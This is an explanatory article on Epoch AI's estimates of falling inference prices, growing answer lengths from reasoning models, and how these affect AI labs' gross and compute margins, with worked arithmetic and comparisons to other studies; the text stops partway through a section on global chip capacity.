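# Epoch AI's evidence on inference prices, inference spending and AI labs' margins

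## How could inference scaling squeeze an AI lab's margins?

AI labs such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, earn most of their revenue from inference, which means running trained models to answer customers' requests. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast, but newer models do far more computation per request and people send more requests. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, has published detailed estimates of both the fall in price and the growth in computation. People disagree about whether computation is growing faster than its cost is falling, and so reducing the labs' profits. Most of that disagreement comes down to a few definitions and some short algebra.

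### From training to inference

A language model handles text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. It reads a request and then writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token takes another round of computation, so writing a 2,000-token answer takes about ten times as much computation as writing a 200-token one. Providers that charge by use quote prices per million tokens.

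R&D compute is everything a lab spends on computation to develop a model. It covers experiments, data generation and training runs, in which the lab adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The final training run, which produces the version that customers get, is only one part of the total. None of this spending depends on how many people later use the model, so the amount per customer falls as the customer base grows. A $1 billion development bill, for example, comes to $100 per customer with 10 million customers and $10 with 100 million. Inference spending, by contrast, grows with use, because the millionth request costs about as much to serve as the first.

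For years, labs improved their models mainly by making training runs bigger. This kept their business similar to a software company's, with large upfront costs and small costs for each extra customer. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that labs would resemble software companies less if the extra compute went into inference instead.

Inference scaling means getting better answers by spending more compute on each request. A lab can run the model several times and pick the best attempt, or it can let the model write at length before answering. Labs train reasoning models to do the latter by writing out a long chain of thought. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, with charts of its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Accuracy rose when OpenAI trained the model for longer by reinforcement learning, which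 rewards successful attempts, and also when the model spent more compute on each problem. Both charts showed compute on a logarithmic axis, and each further step up in accuracy multiplied the compute required, which raises the cost.

According to Ord, ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in compute for pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. OpenAI demonstrated o3, the successor to o1, using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. A lab can vary inference compute by task, using a thousand times the usual amount on a deep mathematical problem and the usual amount on a simple question, whereas a larger pre-trained model costs more to run on both.

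### Prices, costs and three margins

The price per token is what a customer pays the provider. The cost per token is what the provider spends to process or generate it, chiefly on chips, electricity and data centres. Prices are public, but providers usually keep their costs secret. A lab with a model that nobody can match may charge several times its cost, and a lab trying to win customers quickly may charge less than its cost. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) described today's AI prices as below cost, a subsidy like the one Amazon once used to build its customer base, and predicted that stock-market investors would demand wider margins. A fall in price alone is therefore weak evidence about profit, because the provider may have found a cheaper way to run the model or may have accepted a thinner margin.

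Total spending doesn't show whether margins are being squeezed either, because that depends on whether the inference bill grows faster than revenue. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described compute costs as plummeting while usage grew even faster, so total spending kept rising. The article called this a Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient. If a lab's revenue triples along with its inference bill, its margin stays the same.

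Three margins come up in the debate, and people often quote them side by side as if they were interchangeable.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving users, which for an AI lab is mostly inference compute. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), Epoch's study of the finances of OpenAI's GPT-5, subtracts the cost of compute for all users, free and paying. Strict accounting would also subtract some staff costs, such as customer service, and the share of revenue that OpenAI pays its partner Microsoft. The study leaves out the staff costs because they are probably small, and the Microsoft payments because they split revenue between two companies and are not a cost of running a model.

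Compute margin is a narrower measure, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the compute used to serve paying users. *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* (Muppidi), an article in the technology publication The Information, made it public, relying on a person with knowledge of OpenAI's finances. Fortune (2025) called it an internal figure, and it is not a standard accounting measure. It excludes the cost of serving free users, so it makes a company with many of them look more profitable than it is.

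Operating margin is the share of revenue left after all running costs, including salaries, marketing, offices and, for most companies, research. Sevilla and colleagues left R&D and the payments to Microsoft out of the operating margin they calculated for GPT-5, because they wanted to know first whether the model's revenue covered the cost of running it, and then whether it had earned back its development cost. Their figure will therefore be higher than the operating margin of an ordinary software company with the same revenue and costs.

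A company can book the compute that free users consume as a cost of service or, because a free chatbot is also an advertisement, as marketing. The choice affects its gross margin but not its operating margin. Press reports of OpenAI's marketing budget for 2024 and 2025 were inconsistent, and Sevilla and colleagues concluded that the later figure probably included compute for free users. In March 2026 they revised their study to take that compute out of marketing.

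### The arithmetic

Write c for the cost per token, p for the price per token and n for the number of tokens that a customer uses. A customer who pays by the token brings in pn and costs cn, so

gross margin = (pn − cn) / pn = 1 − c/p.

The number of tokens cancels out. If a reasoning model writes ten times as much to answer the same question, the customer's bill and the provider's cost both rise tenfold, and the margin stays put. (Providers generally charge for the chain of thought as well as for the answer.)

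A subscriber pays a flat fee, R, whatever the use. Then

gross margin = 1 − nc/R,

and n no longer cancels. Longer answers raise the cost and bring in nothing.

In an invented example, a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses 2 million tokens, which cost the lab $5 per million. The lab spends $10 and keeps $10, a margin of 50%. Then the lab brings in a reasoning model and the subscriber's use triples, while better chips and software halve the cost per token. The lab now spends $15 to earn the same $20, so its margin falls to 25%. A second invented customer has the same use and the same costs but pays by the token, at a price that starts at $10 per million and also halves. This customer's monthly bill rises from $20 to $30, and the lab's margin stays at 50%.

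| Invented customer | Tokens per month | Revenue | Inference cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber, before | 2 million | $20 | $10 | 50% |
| Subscriber, after | 6 million | $20 | $15 | 25% |
| Pays by the token, before | 2 million | $20 | $10 | 50% |
| Pays by the token, after | 6 million | $30 | $15 | 50% |

Both customers cost the lab the same amount throughout, so the difference in profit comes entirely from revenue. The lab's monthly profit falls from $10 to $5 on the subscriber and rises from $10 to $15 on the other customer.

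If a subscriber's use grows by a factor g while the cost per token falls by a factor d, the cost of serving that subscriber is multiplied by g/d, and a margin of m becomes 1 − (g/d)(1 − m). Cheaper tokens therefore fully offset longer answers only if d is at least as large as g. In the table, g = 3 and d = 2, so the margin falls from 50% to 25%. If the cost per token had fallen to a third, the margin would have stayed at 50%, and if it had fallen to a quarter, the margin would have risen.

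Billing by the token protects a lab's margin from long answers but not from competitors. Suppose rivals force the price down by half, from $10 to $5 per million tokens, while the cost falls by only a quarter, from $5 to $3.75. The margin drops to 25%, the same as the margin on the subscriber, even though answers have not become longer. Someone who saw only the margin in the lab's accounts could not tell whether longer answers or competition had reduced it.

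The cancellation also assumes that c stays the same as answers grow. This is only roughly true, because a model has to keep its chain of thought in memory and refer back to it, which can make later tokens more expensive than early ones. If the price per token doesn't rise with length, the margin on long answers will then be slightly lower. Customers whose bills go up tenfold may also switch to a model that thinks less, and the lab then loses revenue even though its margin on each token hasn't changed.

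Free users add cost but no subscription revenue. If the free users who come with each subscriber consume f tokens between them, the gross margin on a subscription business is 1 − (n + f)c/R. If the lab in the invented example also serves 1 million free tokens for every subscriber, these cost $5 at the outset and lower the gross margin from 50% to 25%. After use triples for everyone and the cost per token halves, the lab spends $22.50 for every $20 it takes in, a gross margin of −12.5%. The compute margin, which ignores the free users, is still positive, at 25%. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that free users took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's spending on inference in 2025. Advertising can recover some of that cost, and OpenAI has begun to show ads to some ChatGPT users.

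Labs can also change the terms of a subscription. They can cap the number of long answers, send easy questions to a smaller model, or sell heavy use separately. OpenAI did the last of these early on, and Ord noted that it charged ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference compute. Each of these measures ties revenue or use more closely to cost, which makes a subscription somewhat more like billing by the token. A lab's exposure to inference scaling therefore depends on how much of its business comes from customers who pay by the token, how much comes from subscribers and under what limits, and how many people use the product for free.

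### Epoch AI, its sources and its interests

Applying these formulas requires prices, costs, token counts and revenues. Labs publish prices much more readily than the rest, and Epoch AI has tried to fill in the others. Its *For press* page describes it as a "nonadvocacy research nonprofit" founded in 2022. Epoch AI combines providers' public price lists with benchmark results (models' scores on standard tests) to calculate the price at fixed performance, which is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score.

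Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) presented a database of AI companies' revenue, funding, staff, usage and spending on compute, and *The finances of AI* gathers its later work on what models cost to build and run. Epoch AI depends mostly on journalists for information about company finances. The GPT-5 study drew on statements by OpenAI and its staff and on reports in The Information, CNBC and the Wall Street Journal. To break down Anthropic's spending, Epoch AI used the company's projections for 2025, which The Information had reported and which Anthropic regarded as optimistic.

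These inputs vary widely in quality. Anyone can check a list price, but a leaked account may come from one unnamed person, and a projection is only a plan. Where no figure exists, Epoch assumes one. For example, Sevilla and colleagues assigned 40% of OpenAI's staff pay to inference because inference used about 40% of its compute, and they called the split uncertain. Five weeks after publishing the study, they raised their estimate of inference costs, based on new information and comments from people familiar with the matter.

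Epoch has financial ties to the companies it measures. Most of its money comes from donors, chiefly the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, but Epoch AI's *Funders* page also lists work for OpenAI between 2024 and 2026, a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024, and projects for Google DeepMind, xAI and investment firms. Epoch also holds some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It requires full editorial independence over work it can publish, and the GPT-5 study includes a notice that Epoch has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic and that neither company reviewed or endorsed the analysis. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and Epoch acknowledges in *What is Epoch?* that it made a mistake by disclosing that funding too narrowly.

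The GPT-5 study is some evidence that such ties don't tilt the estimates in the labs' favour, since its findings were less optimistic than the accounts given by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei. The dependence on leaks is the more serious weakness, because an error in a single reported figure for inference spending directly changes the estimated margin.

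## How fast have inference prices fallen, and have costs fallen with them?

In March 2025, Epoch published its first large estimate of how fast the price of a fixed level of performance was falling (Adamczewski 2025, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*). The estimated rate ranged from 9x to 900x a year, depending on the test and the score. (At 9x a year, a price ends the year at a ninth of where it began.) So wide a range is hard to interpret without knowing how Epoch produced it.

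### Epoch's method

Epoch AI used six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), MATH-500 and MATH level 5 (mathematics), HumanEval (coding) and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Whenever a model beat all earlier models on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. For each threshold, Epoch made a short list of record-low prices, keeping a model only if it reached the threshold at a lower price than every earlier model that had done so.

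Providers charge one rate for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for those it writes (output). Epoch combined the two in a weighted average, with three input tokens for every output token. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so its price in the study is (3 × 30 + 60) / 4 = $37.50 per million tokens. Epoch left out reasoning models, which write so many more tokens that their price per token makes them look cheaper than they are.

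Finally, Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price against release date wherever it had at least four record-low prices. If log price falls by b each year, the price itself falls by a factor of e^b. The 21 resulting trends drew on just 36 distinct price observations and showed a median fall of 50x a year.

### GPT-4's level, step by step

GPT-4 scores 33% on GPQA Diamond. These are the record-low prices for matching it, next to the values on Epoch's fitted line.

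| Released | Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

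The price fell about 312-fold in 21 months from the first price to the last, or 26x a year. Epoch's published rate is 40x a year because its fitted line starts above the first price and ends below the last. Neither rate describes the path very well, because the price fell by a factor of 115 between November 2023 and May 2024, then only from 13 cents to 12 over the next seven months.

The threshold is also low. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing alone gets about 25%. Epoch had no score for the original GPT-4 and assumed that it matched a version from three months later. Scores on this test have a standard error of around 3 points, and Claude 3 Haiku, which cut the record price from $6.00 to $0.50, only just matched GPT-4, so it may not have truly reached the threshold. This doesn't matter much, because two other models passed the threshold in April 2024 at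 $1.20 and $0.89, and Gemini 1.5 Flash followed in May.

### The top of the range

The 900x figure is far less robust. It is based on the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on the same test. Epoch had four such prices over seven months: $7.50 for GPT-4o in May 2024, $6.00 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, $2.19 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September, and $0.12 in December for Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that also scored exactly 53%. The first and last prices imply a fall of about 1,160x a year. Without Phi 4, the lowest price in Epoch's data would have been $0.18, for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, and the same calculation would give about 160x. Including Phi 4 therefore raises the result sevenfold. Phi 4's price is also the last one in nine of the 21 trends.

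The slowest trend covers a longer period. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo at coding fell from $3.25 in June 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, or by 9x a year.

When Epoch dropped all prices from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50x to 200x a year. Epoch took this as a sign that the decline had recently sped up, but warned that the fastest drops might not last. Short periods also inflate annual rates. A single cheap release can cut prices tenfold, which is 10x a year when measured over a year but 100x a year when measured over six months.

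### Contamination, token counts and reasoning

Benchmark scores can overstate what a cheap model can do. Developers sometimes train on test questions by accident or choose training data with a test in mind, and Epoch thought the latter had become more common since 2024. A small model whose GPQA Diamond score was inflated in either way could be counted as a cheap substitute for GPT-4o even though it performs worse in everyday use.

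Chatbot Arena offers a partial check on whether leaked questions explain the decline, because its users write their own questions and there is no answer key. The price of matching GPT-4 there fell from $37.50 to $0.07 in under 19 months, an average of more than 50x a year between the first and last prices. That is faster than on GPQA Diamond, so leaked questions can't explain the whole decline. However, developers can also raise Arena scores by tuning a chatbot's style to please voters.

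Price per token could also mislead if cheap models wrote longer answers. Epoch compared price per token with the total cost of running the benchmark for six of the trends, and the two mostly moved together. The widest gap was for performance at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400x a year and the total cost fell 200x.

This check doesn't cover reasoning models, which now matter most for the argument about margins. Epoch AI conceded that the 2025 study "isn't ideal evidence" on that question in a footnote to *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), its reply to Toby Ord's work on inference scaling. The study excludes reasoning models and tasks where a longer answer is better, and it is probably unusually vulnerable to contamination. In the reply, Epoch estimated that the cost of a given capability falls "very roughly" 5–10x a year.

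### Later and lower estimates

Epoch replaced the old figures in September 2026. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13x a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It uses the lowest cost per question at a given score, which accounts for the number of tokens a model writes as well as its price per token.

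Prices fell much faster in the example that Epoch chose to publicise than they did on average. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question in January 2025. (They give its release date as 31 January, which is when the smaller o3-mini was released.) *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the figure for GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026 at $0.0004. That is a 725-fold drop in under 18 months, or at least 80-fold a year, which is six times the average rate.

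An independent group at MIT got a lower figure still. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged for them, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, they estimated that the price of reaching a given score fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7x a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, was 4.7x a year, but it rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall at all.

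Gundlach and colleagues gave three reasons why their results differ from Epoch's 2025 range: they counted tokens, left out the early period when prices may have dropped unusually fast, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. They agreed with Epoch that prices fall faster for higher levels of performance. In their top band of GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31x a year, compared with 1.7x in the lowest band. Their 90% intervals are wide (2.4x to 11.5x for GPQA Diamond, 5.3x to 25.9x for mathematics). Roodman's 13x is within the mathematics interval and just above the GPQA Diamond one.

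*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports much slower price declines. It groups models by their price per million input tokens and estimates that prices halved every 1.1 years in the economy tier (under $0.50), every 1.55 years in the middle tier ($0.50 to $5) and every 3.6 years in the flagship tier (over $5). These rates are equivalent to falls of about 1.9x, 1.6x and 1.2x a year.

| Source | What the rate tracks | Fall per year |
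|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Lowest price per token at a given score, without reasoning models | 9x–900x, median 50x |
| Roodman | Lowest cost per question at a given score | 13x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5x–10x |
| Du | Input price per token within a price tier | 1.2x–1.9x |

Du's rates are slow mainly because they don't hold performance constant. When a model with GPT-4's abilities becomes available for 15 cents, it is counted in the economy tier rather than the flagship tier, so neither tier's average shows the saving. The curves also fit badly, with time explaining 19% of the variation in economy prices, 31% in the middle tier and 3% among flagships. Du also applied the tier boundaries inconsistently, since the middle tier's typical price path begins with GPT-4 at $30. The tiers are still a fair guide to what a customer sees on a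 price list. On 28 March 2026, the median price among 318 models was $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, while o1-pro, the most expensive, cost $150 and $600.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combines 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers with benchmark scores, covering January 2025 to July 2026. Quality-adjusted prices per token fell about seven times as fast as prices in an index that follows the same models from month to month. Providers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Instead, they release a better model at a similar price, which lowers the price of a given level of ability on the day of release.

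### Why the same performance got cheaper

Epoch's 2025 study did not model the causes of falling prices. Its 2026 reply to Ord lists several, most of them technical. In distillation, developers train a small model on the answers of a large one, which can give it much of the large model's ability with far less computation per token. Developers can also build a model that uses only some of its parameters (the internal numbers set in training) for each token. Du notes that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, or about one in 18. Other techniques speed up a model without changing its abilities. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Newer models may also need fewer tokens, as Epoch found on its FrontierMath benchmark.

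Some of these gains may be smaller than they look. Epoch AI warned that distilled models tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks. It also warned that a model below some size probably can't have strong general abilities, however well its developers train it.

Cheaper chips account for a modest part of the fall in prices. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, computing performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Dividing Roodman's 13x by 1.49 leaves a factor of almost nine for better software, smaller models and any change in profit. Gundlach and colleagues did a similar calculation for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Prices for those models fell by a little under 5x a year, and removing the effect of cheaper chips left about 3x, which the group credits to better algorithms.

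### Lower costs or thinner margins?

Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. A fall in that price therefore mostly reflects a fall in cost. If prices across the whole market fall faster, the difference may come from shrinking margins. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell at nearly the same rate, 5.3x a year for all models and 4.6x for open-weight ones. In mathematics, they fell 11.7x a year for all models and 4.7x for open-weight ones, which leaves a factor of 2.5 a year that could be due to competition. The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily, and the method assumes that hosts of open models don't sell at a loss and that closed models are improving technically at the same pace as open ones.

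In an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues went further and attributed much of the steepest declines, those of 100x to 1,000x a year, to competition and other non-technical factors. Declines from those factors have to end once prices reach cost, whereas technical progress can continue. They also found that input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices. Epoch weights input over output 3:1, so its figures will overstate the saving for anyone whose model produces long outputs.

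Du estimates that the market shifted to price competition in May 2024, when GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 were released within days of each other. The evidence for that date is weaker than its p-value of 0.005 suggests, because Du tested every possible date and kept the one with the strongest result. Du has better evidence from early 2025, when the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sold for $0.55 per million input tokens and OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du infers that o1's price reflected market power. It may have, but R1 could have been cheaper to run, or DeepSeek could have been selling below cost, and Du has no data on either company's costs.

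Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that thinner margins might explain some of the price drops, but that it "didn't find clear evidence for this". By December, in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), it interpreted the same drops as a sign of a more competitive market and large efficiency gains. That is a reasonable guess, but the earlier study had not tested it.

Shrinking margins can explain only part of the fall in price. If OpenAI had a 90% gross margin on GPT-4 in 2023 and competition later eliminated all profit at that level of performance, the price could have fallen tenfold with no change in cost. It fell 312-fold, so the cost must also have fallen about 31-fold. Even if the last seller was charging only half its cost, the cost fell about 16-fold. Most of the price decline at fixed performance is therefore almost certainly due to a real fall in cost, provided that the benchmark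 scores reflect real performance.

But labs earn most of their money on current models, not on 2023-level performance, so the 13x rate is the wrong measure of the price per token that affects their margins. New models have tended to launch at prices close to those of the models they replace. If the cost per token falls meanwhile, the margin widens. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* contains some evidence that this cost is falling. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6x while computing capacity grew 2.6x, so each unit of computing power handled nearly 1.8 times as much work. But prices may not hold up. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported in October that token price indexes had fallen sharply in recent months.

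The best models, meanwhile, have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the bill for running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose by 3x to 18x a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. This rate is a rough estimate, since their data contain only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The bill can rise even as token prices fall. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the bill goes up tenfold. They measured the bill at list prices, which a lab collects from customers who pay by the token but not from subscribers.

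## Do longer answers and heavier use cancel the savings?

Cheaper tokens save a lab money only if its customers don't use proportionally more of them. Token use can grow because models write more to answer the same question, and because people ask for more. Epoch has measured the length of answers directly, but its evidence on total use is much rougher.

### The length of an answer

In spring 2025, Epoch AI reported that language models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. It had measured the average number of tokens each model wrote per question on GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition. The questions stayed the same, so the trend can't come from people asking harder ones. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper by the company DatologyAI, gives Epoch's growth rates as about 2.2x a year for ordinary models and 5x a year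 for reasoning models, which wrote about eight times as much as the others.

These are the average token counts for some of OpenAI's models in Epoch AI's data:

| Model | Released | Reasoning model | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | No | 216 | 349 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 588 | 671 | 736 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No | 797 | 1,300 | 3,812 |
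| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 2,990 | 3,640 | 8,308 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 6,358 | 4,133 | 10,845 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 7,607 | 3,219 | 13,525 |

The growth rate of answer length looks reliable for ordinary models. GPT-4.1's answers on GPQA Diamond were 3.7 times as long as GPT-4's, which means length about doubled each year over 22 months. The 5x rate for reasoning models is much less reliable, because every reasoning model in the data came out within seven months. Answers on GPQA Diamond more than doubled in length from o1-preview to o1. From o1 to o3, they grew by a fifth on GPQA Diamond and got shorter on MATH level 5.

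Switching reasoning on makes a bigger difference than a year of either trend. Epoch tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, reasoning lengthened its answers from 591 tokens to 13,013 and raised its score from 66% to 77%. On the mock AIME, its answers grew from 1,436 tokens to 26,990 and its score rose from 22% to 58%. A lab that turns reasoning on for its subscribers could therefore pay around 20 times as much to answer some questions while collecting the same monthly fee.

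Some of the extra length is waste. DatologyAI compared small models that answer questions about images. One of its own used about 30 tokens per answer, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B used 1,284 and was barely more accurate (70.4% against 69.1%). Qwen3.5-4B used 35 times as much computation per correct answer. DatologyAI was promoting its own method of selecting training data, and these models are far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. But Epoch AI notes that Anthropic also made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

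### Ord's case for a lasting burden

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) argued that long answers were the main source of recent progress. If so, they would be hard to avoid. Reinforcement learning makes a model somewhat better at reasoning of a given length, but Ord attributed most of the improvement to the much longer reasoning it also lets the model use well, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. By his estimate, this training added only about 1% to the cost of developing the first reasoning models, but using them at full strength multiplied the cost of each answer by 30. A lab pays that cost on every use, so it can't spread it over more customers.

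Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes more of the gain to reasoning training. Epoch compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. It had to assume that the two models differed only in reasoning training. But even with extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of the gain that Epoch attributed to training also came with longer answers.

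Ord then asked how much reinforcement learning a lab would need to get the same improvement without longer answers. He used the two charts of AIME accuracy that OpenAI published with o1. Their compute axes had no numbers, but Ord judged that each covered a hundredfold range. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference and from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning line was about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference (100x) or four in reinforcement learning (10,000x). More generally, a k-fold increase in inference is worth about a k²-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

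The 10,000x figure is sensitive to small errors in reading the charts. A rise of 33 points over two tenfold increases is 16.5 points per increase. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes about 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300x. Results from later models gave Ord some support. A chart from the launch of o3 showed accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. OpenAI also gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts.

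Even at this poor exchange rate, scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile for labs while it was a tiny part of their training budgets. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total training compute by only 9% (from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute), and the lab avoids having to triple the length of every answer. Once a lab uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other labs were close. He concluded that further gains from compute would have to come mostly from inference, which has recurring costs.

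### Epoch's reply

In a February 2026 response, Epoch AI agreed that harder tasks often need longer outputs and that labs can't spread this cost over more users, but doubted that the burden would last. Ord's related work on the cost of running models covered only models that were the best available at release, so it missed the cheaper models that later did the same tasks. If prices fall 10x a year, the fast end of Epoch's estimate for a fixed capability, a job that an AI system could first do for $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At 5x a year, the slow end, it would cost $2,000 after two years.

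Epoch's worked example comes from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini on high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on low effort reached the same score with about 5 million. Token use fell 8.6-fold, but the cost at list prices fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months equals about 5x a year, at the bottom of Epoch's range.

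The FrontierMath result shows that answers to a given question can get much shorter as models improve, the opposite of the trend in the 2025 data. But it compares two models on one test, and it measures what a customer would pay. If OpenAI earned a higher margin on GPT-5.2's tokens than on o4-mini's, its own cost fell by more than a factor of three.

Epoch also regarded Ord's 10,000x estimate as weak evidence because it relied on a handful of points on charts with unlabelled axes. Better training methods can change the slope on those charts. In one experiment Epoch cited, each tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy more than twice as much with an improved reinforcement learning method as with an older one. Doubling Ord's slope for reinforcement learning would make it as effective as inference and eliminate the gap. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it is unclear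 whether a large lab could get the same improvement. Epoch argued that OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was cheap and had probably improved it considerably since.

The two arguments are compatible. Epoch has good evidence that a task gets cheaper once a model can do it. Ord is writing about tasks that only the newest models can do, and Epoch accepts that these can be expensive at first. Both arguments fit the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the cost of top benchmark scores has gone up while the cost of any given score has gone down. A lab's margin depends on how quickly customers move on to the expensive tasks, and neither Ord nor Epoch had data on that.

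### Larger tasks or more effort?

Customers who move to harder tasks don't necessarily get less for their money. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt distinguished two reasons why models use more compute: they may use more on tasks of the same size, or they may take on tasks that would also take a person longer. Greenblatt proposed comparing the model's cost with the cost of paying a person to do the same work.

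Suppose a model uses $5 of compute to do an hour of work that would cost $100 if a person did it. A later model uses $40 of compute to do a full day's work, which would cost $800 from a person. The compute bill has risen eightfold, but it is still 5% of the human cost. If the later model instead used $40 of compute on the original one-hour task, the bill would be 40% of the human cost, and a few more increases of that kind would make the model more expensive than a person. Greenblatt reserved the term "inference scaling" for this second kind of increase, because the cost of human labor limits how far it can go.

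Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models completing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost. He thought some results, such as the gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, were exceptions that probably depended on much more compute relative to human cost. His graphs used invented data, so his view remains a conjecture. A reader suggested testing it by checking whether the cost of inference doubles faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete.

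The distinction affects margins because it affects what a lab can charge. A company that gets a day's work for $40 has good reason to pay a bill eight times as large, and if it pays by the token, the lab's profit grows with the bill. A subscriber who assigns day-long tasks for the same monthly fee costs the lab eight times as much. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI noted that the main subscriptions had mostly kept the same nominal price, while providers added more expensive tiers such as the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro.

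### Can the world's chips keep up?

Epoch wrote that article mainly to compare growth in total demand for tokens with growth in the capacity to produce them. To estimate capacity, it imagined that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, were running Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. It calculated how long a rack of 72 chips would take to read requests and write answers, then adjusted the result to match 111 real test runs of a near-identical model.

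A model reads many input tokens at once, so calculation speed limits that stage. To write each new token, though, the chips have to load the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory again, so memory speed limits writing. One load can serve hundreds of users together, so a busy system produces tokens more cheaply than a quiet one. In Epoch's simplified calculation, adding users to a rack stopped helping at around 870 users when each request had 8,000 input tokens, but at 130 when each had 25,000.

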